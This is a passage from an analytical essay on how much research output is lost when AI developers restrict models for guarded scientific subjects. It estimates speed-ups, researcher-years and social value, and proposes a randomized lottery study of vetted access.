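The gains of 15 to 16 times would mean that people still do only 6 to 7% of the work, measured by cost. The model's figure for laboratory fields, a gain of three to four times, is harder to explain. Radar Digital reports that scientists in biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40% of their time on physical work, which by a simple calculation would limit the gain to 2.5 times.

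The likely reason is that the model holds the research budget constant, so the gain depends on physical work's share of the cost, not its share of the hours. Suppose a project needs 60 hours of desk work at $75 an hour and 40 hours of bench work at $50 an hour. The desk work costs $4,500 and the bench work $2,000. If AI did the desk work for almost nothing, the laboratory could spend the savings on more bench work, and the $6,500 that used to pay for one project would pay for about 3.25. A gain of three to four times implies that physical work makes up a quarter to a third of the cost. The model might also let scientists replace some experiments with extra analysis, which would raise the maximum gain too.

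The cost of materials could reduce this advantage. If each project in the example also used $3,000 of chemicals and machine time, its cost would fall only from $9,500 to $5,000, and the same budget would pay for 1.9 projects instead of one. Radar Digital notes that the simulations don't fully account for spending on equipment and materials. An estimate of three to four times is therefore probably too high for a field with expensive experiments, even if AI does all the desk work.

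### Amodei's prediction for biology

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, as Techno-Science's *What if AI made researchers and engineers more indispensable than ever?* recounts. By the bottleneck formula, that roughly tenfold speed-up would require at least 90% of the work to become almost instant. Anthropic's own economists estimate a speed-up of only three to four times for biology when AI does everything except the physical part.

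The claim could still be right, because the formula measures the amount of work done, and progress depends on what that work reveals. If AI let a laboratory run 2.5 times as many experiments and raised the share that led to a discovery from 5% to 20%, discoveries would rise tenfold. Anthropic's model doesn't fully account for the quality of hypotheses, so it would miss most of this gain. Amodei's prediction also depends on AI more capable than today's, which might run automated laboratories as well.

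The disagreement is largely about whether AI can choose much better experiments than people do. The evidence on current systems is mixed. Better screening could have found the Florida physicists' three new crystals in a third of the attempts, but Kirgis and colleagues' agents abandoned reasonable ideas after weak tests. In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, TsviBT (2026) asks which biological tasks would go 10 or 100 times faster if AI stayed broadly like today's. TsviBT gives designing novel experiments and conceptual understanding as examples of work that would speed up only a bit. If that is right, AI of the present kind will do more to increase the number of experiments than to improve them.

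A second objection is that faster laboratory work shortens only part of medical research, because discoveries still have to go through clinical trials, and doctors need time to see whether patients get better. If a drug takes 12 years to develop, including three before any trial, eliminating those three years would make development a third faster (12 ÷ 9). Cody Tranbarger, the founder and only employee of Mithril Medicine, used Claude to organise the work of 11 outside laboratories on treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy. He went from an idea to promising results in mice in under 18 months, but human trials can't begin before the end of 2028, according to Inc. Russia.

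AI can speed up the paperwork around clinical trials. Inc. Russia reports that Claude wrote the first draft of a regulatory document for the drug company Enveda in four hours, compared with about three months by hand. This would help most where a document is holding up the next step. Outside medicine, Techno-Science points out that knowledge could accumulate faster than engineers can use it, because a material that works in a laboratory still has to be made cheaply and safely in bulk.

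Amodei's claim is about future systems, so it isn't an estimate of the speed-up from a model that a developer restricts in 2026. It does suggest that restrictions could eventually lead to much larger losses of science. If an unrestricted model made biology ten times as fast and the best substitute made it 2.5 times as fast, blocked researchers would lose three-quarters of their potential output.

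### From slower work to lost research

Call the speed-up with the restricted model S1 and the speed-up with the substitute S0. In a year, a researcher with the restricted model does as much as S1 years of unaided work, while one with the substitute does S0 years' worth. The restriction therefore removes a share (S1 − S0)/S1 of what the researcher would have done. Multiplying by the number of people and the time gives the total:

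lost researcher-years = researchers × years × share affected × (S1 − S0)/S1

If a restriction affects 20% of a hypothetical field of 10,000 researchers for six months, it affects 1,000 researcher-years of work. If S1 is 1.40, close to Anthropic's figure for chemistry, and S0 is 1.35, the loss is 3.6% of those years, or about 36 researcher-years. If S1 is 2.0 and S0 is still 1.35, the loss is 32.5%, or 325 researcher-years.

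The bottleneck formula helps explain how two plausible guesses can differ by a factor of nine. With f = 0.38, an assistant that does its tasks four times as fast as a person gives an overall speedup of 1.40, and one that does them 3.15 times as fast gives 1.35. The restricted model is over a quarter faster than the substitute at these tasks, but they take up so little of the scientist's remaining time that overall output rises by under 4%. While f stays at 0.38, S1 can't exceed about 1.6, however fast the model is. To reach 2.0, the restricted model would have to help with work that the substitute can't help with at all, for instance by making 60% of the project six times as fast.

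The size of the loss depends heavily on whether the restricted model does familiar tasks a little better or can do new ones. A ten-point lead on a benchmark could mean either. A developer could learn more by finding tasks in virology or drug design that its restricted model completes and the fallback never does.

A filter that blocks only some of a scientist's requests reduces output less than one that blocks them all, if the fallback model is the same. Suppose 10 of the 38 days of desk work involve guarded subjects, and the restricted model would speed up desk work four times and the fallback three times. Sending only those 10 days of work to the fallback reduces output by about 1%, compared with about 4% for sending all 38. If the scientist has to do the 10 days of work by hand, the loss is nearly 10%. A narrow filter with no usable fallback can therefore reduce output more than a broad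 one with a good fallback.

The 36 lost years are years of full-time research by people who have the restricted model, equivalent to 50 years of unaided work. If the 10,000 scientists spend only 36.6% of their time on research, as the average in Anthropic's catalogue suggests, the losses fall from 36 and 325 years to about 13 and 119.

OpenAI has asked its own researchers about something close to the quantity in the formula, namely what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team of 60 with the agents does as much as a team of 100 without them, losing the agents cuts the smaller team's potential output by 40%. In the invented field, a 40% loss would be 400 researcher-years in six months.

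For biology, this is at best an upper guess. The respondents do AI research, which is mostly coding, and they work for the company that makes the agents. They may also have compared the agents with no agents at all, while a blocked biologist usually has a weaker one. In a separate question, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power. People find such trades hard to judge, and a team that actually lost 40% of its members would lose some skills completely. Even so, asking vetted biologists the same question, with Opus 5 named as the alternative, would be an easy way to get a first estimate.

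### Which of the inputs anyone has measured

The formula needs five inputs, and the quality of the evidence for them varies widely.

| Input | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the field | Estimates by field and subfield exist | Counts of those who would use AI for guarded work |
| Length of the restriction | Developers announce most changes | Time that applicants wait for vetting |
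| Share affected | Benchmarks of refusals, which don't sample real requests | Blocked professional users, by subfield |
| S1, with the restricted model | Anthropic's scenarios and scientists' own estimates | A trial with working laboratory scientists |
| S0, with the substitute | Benchmark scores and small tests of open models | A trial with the same scientists and tasks |

The share affected is smaller than the share of scientists who work on guarded subjects, because some of those scientists would not use the model. Anthropic's scenarios assume wide adoption, so combining their S1 with a count of every virologist in the world would exaggerate the loss. The affected share should include people who would have tried the model but never applied for access.

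S1 and S0 are the weakest inputs, and better separate estimates of each wouldn't help much. Suppose one study finds an S1 of 1.40 and another an S0 of 1.35, each with a 10% margin of error. The difference between them is 0.05, with a margin of about 0.19. In the invented example, the loss could then be anywhere between zero and about 175 researcher-years. Most published figures also estimate AI's benefit over unaided work. Only a direct comparison between the restricted model and the substitute can measure the gap precisely enough.

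### What a lost researcher-year is worth

A lost researcher-year can delay a finding or prevent it. The loss from a delay is roughly the finding's yearly benefit multiplied by the length of the delay. If a new treatment would help 2,000 patients a year and a restriction delays it by six months, 1,000 patients miss it. If the laboratory abandons the project, the loss usually ends when someone else makes the same discovery. If that happens three years after the laboratory would have made it, 6,000 patients miss the treatment.

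Some delays do not slow research. Codreanu and colleagues found that many scientists have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If a molecule would have waited six months for a free place in the laboratory, an extra month spent designing it does not delay its test, but the formula would still count that month as lost research. Conversely, the formula misses the wider loss when many other groups need a delayed result before they can start.

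Clinical trial capacity can also limit the value of extra discoveries. If hospitals and companies can test only 20 new drugs a year for a disease, extra candidates just give them a better choice of which 20 to test. The loss from a restriction would then be the difference in quality between the drugs tested with and without it, which a count of researcher-years can't measure.

A few discoveries probably account for most of the value of research. Suppose one project in 1,000 is worth 1,000 units and the rest are worth one unit each. If a restriction stops 36 projects at random, the average loss is 3.6% of the total value. There is about a 4% chance that the most valuable project is among them, in which case more than half of the value is lost. Otherwise the loss is under 2%. Most restrictions would therefore look nearly harmless in hindsight, and a handful of examples would probably miss the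 rare cases that account for much of the average loss. The average would be higher if the restricted subjects contain more than their share of large discoveries, as virology might if it produces the vaccine for the next pandemic.

Economists estimate the social return on research, which is the benefit to society from each dollar spent. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers calculated in 2020 that spending on innovation returns at least about four dollars per dollar on average, even under cautious assumptions. If a researcher-year costs $200,000, the two losses in the invented example equal about $7 million and $65 million of research spending. At that return, the lost research would be worth about $29 million and $260 million to society.

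These last figures are very rough. They use an average return for the whole economy, and the return in virology or toxicology could be far higher or lower. Scientists who get less done also tend to drop their least promising projects first, which would make the lost work less valuable than average. A filter that blocks by subject gives them less choice, because it can stop a laboratory's best project as easily as its worst.

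### A study that would measure the loss

Developers could measure the loss through the schemes that already decide who gets a model with fewer safeguards. When more scientists pass the check than a developer can admit at once, a lottery could decide which laboratories get access first. The others would wait six months, using the public model and anything else they could find. Because everyone in the lottery would have passed the same check, it would not give access to anyone the developer considers a risk. If there were enough places for all, holding some people back for a study would be harder to justify.

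Developers would probably admit the strongest applicants first, so without a lottery the comparison would mix the effect of the model with the effect of being a leading institution. Laboratories are a better unit to randomize than individuals, since a scientist with access could easily put a labmate's question to the model.

An outside team would then collect results for both groups:

- time spent on a sample of tasks, from work records instead of memory
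- the share of planned experiments that work
- papers, datasets and candidate molecules, with graders who don't know which group produced them
- projects started and abandoned on guarded subjects

Six months is too short to see many discoveries, but the study could continue after the second group gets access. If that group catches up within two years, the restriction caused a delay. If it stays behind, or never returns to projects it dropped while waiting, some of the loss is permanent. The follow-up would also show whether the first group's extra candidates were ever tested.

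The smaller the loss, the more laboratories the study needs to detect it. Suppose output varies by about 50% between similar laboratories, after adjusting for their past records. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as 2.0 against 1.35, the study would need about 25 laboratories in each group. Detecting 1.40 against 1.35 would take about 3,000 in each group, probably more than any developer could recruit in biology. About 200 in each group would be enough to detect a gap of 15%. If a study of that size found no gap, the restriction could still be causing a smaller loss, but a loss of hundreds of researcher-years in the invented field would be unlikely.

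Substitutes improve while a study is running. For example, the public Opus 5.5 overtook the vetted-access Mythos 5.1 on a test of protein design. The researchers would therefore have to record which tools the waiting group used and report the gap each month. A shrinking gap would be useful evidence of how long a restriction keeps holding back science.

A lottery among applicants can't measure the loss to people who never apply. Researchers could address this by offering a random selection of small laboratories help with the application and comparing them with similar laboratories that got no offer. A study run by a single developer would also miss the effect of several developers blocking the same work, because applicants still waiting for access could use a rival's model. If Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated, they could randomly assign laboratories to get vetted access from both companies,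 one or neither.

Anthropic is running a related experiment in the social sciences. In early 2026 it surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists as the starting point for a larger study, which includes a randomised trial that gives some researchers access to Claude Code. The company has said it will publish the results. Social scientists rarely work on guarded subjects or need a wet lab, so the trial won't measure the loss in biology. But if its comparison group is free to use other coding agents, it could show how much a particular assistant adds for researchers who already have access to similar tools.
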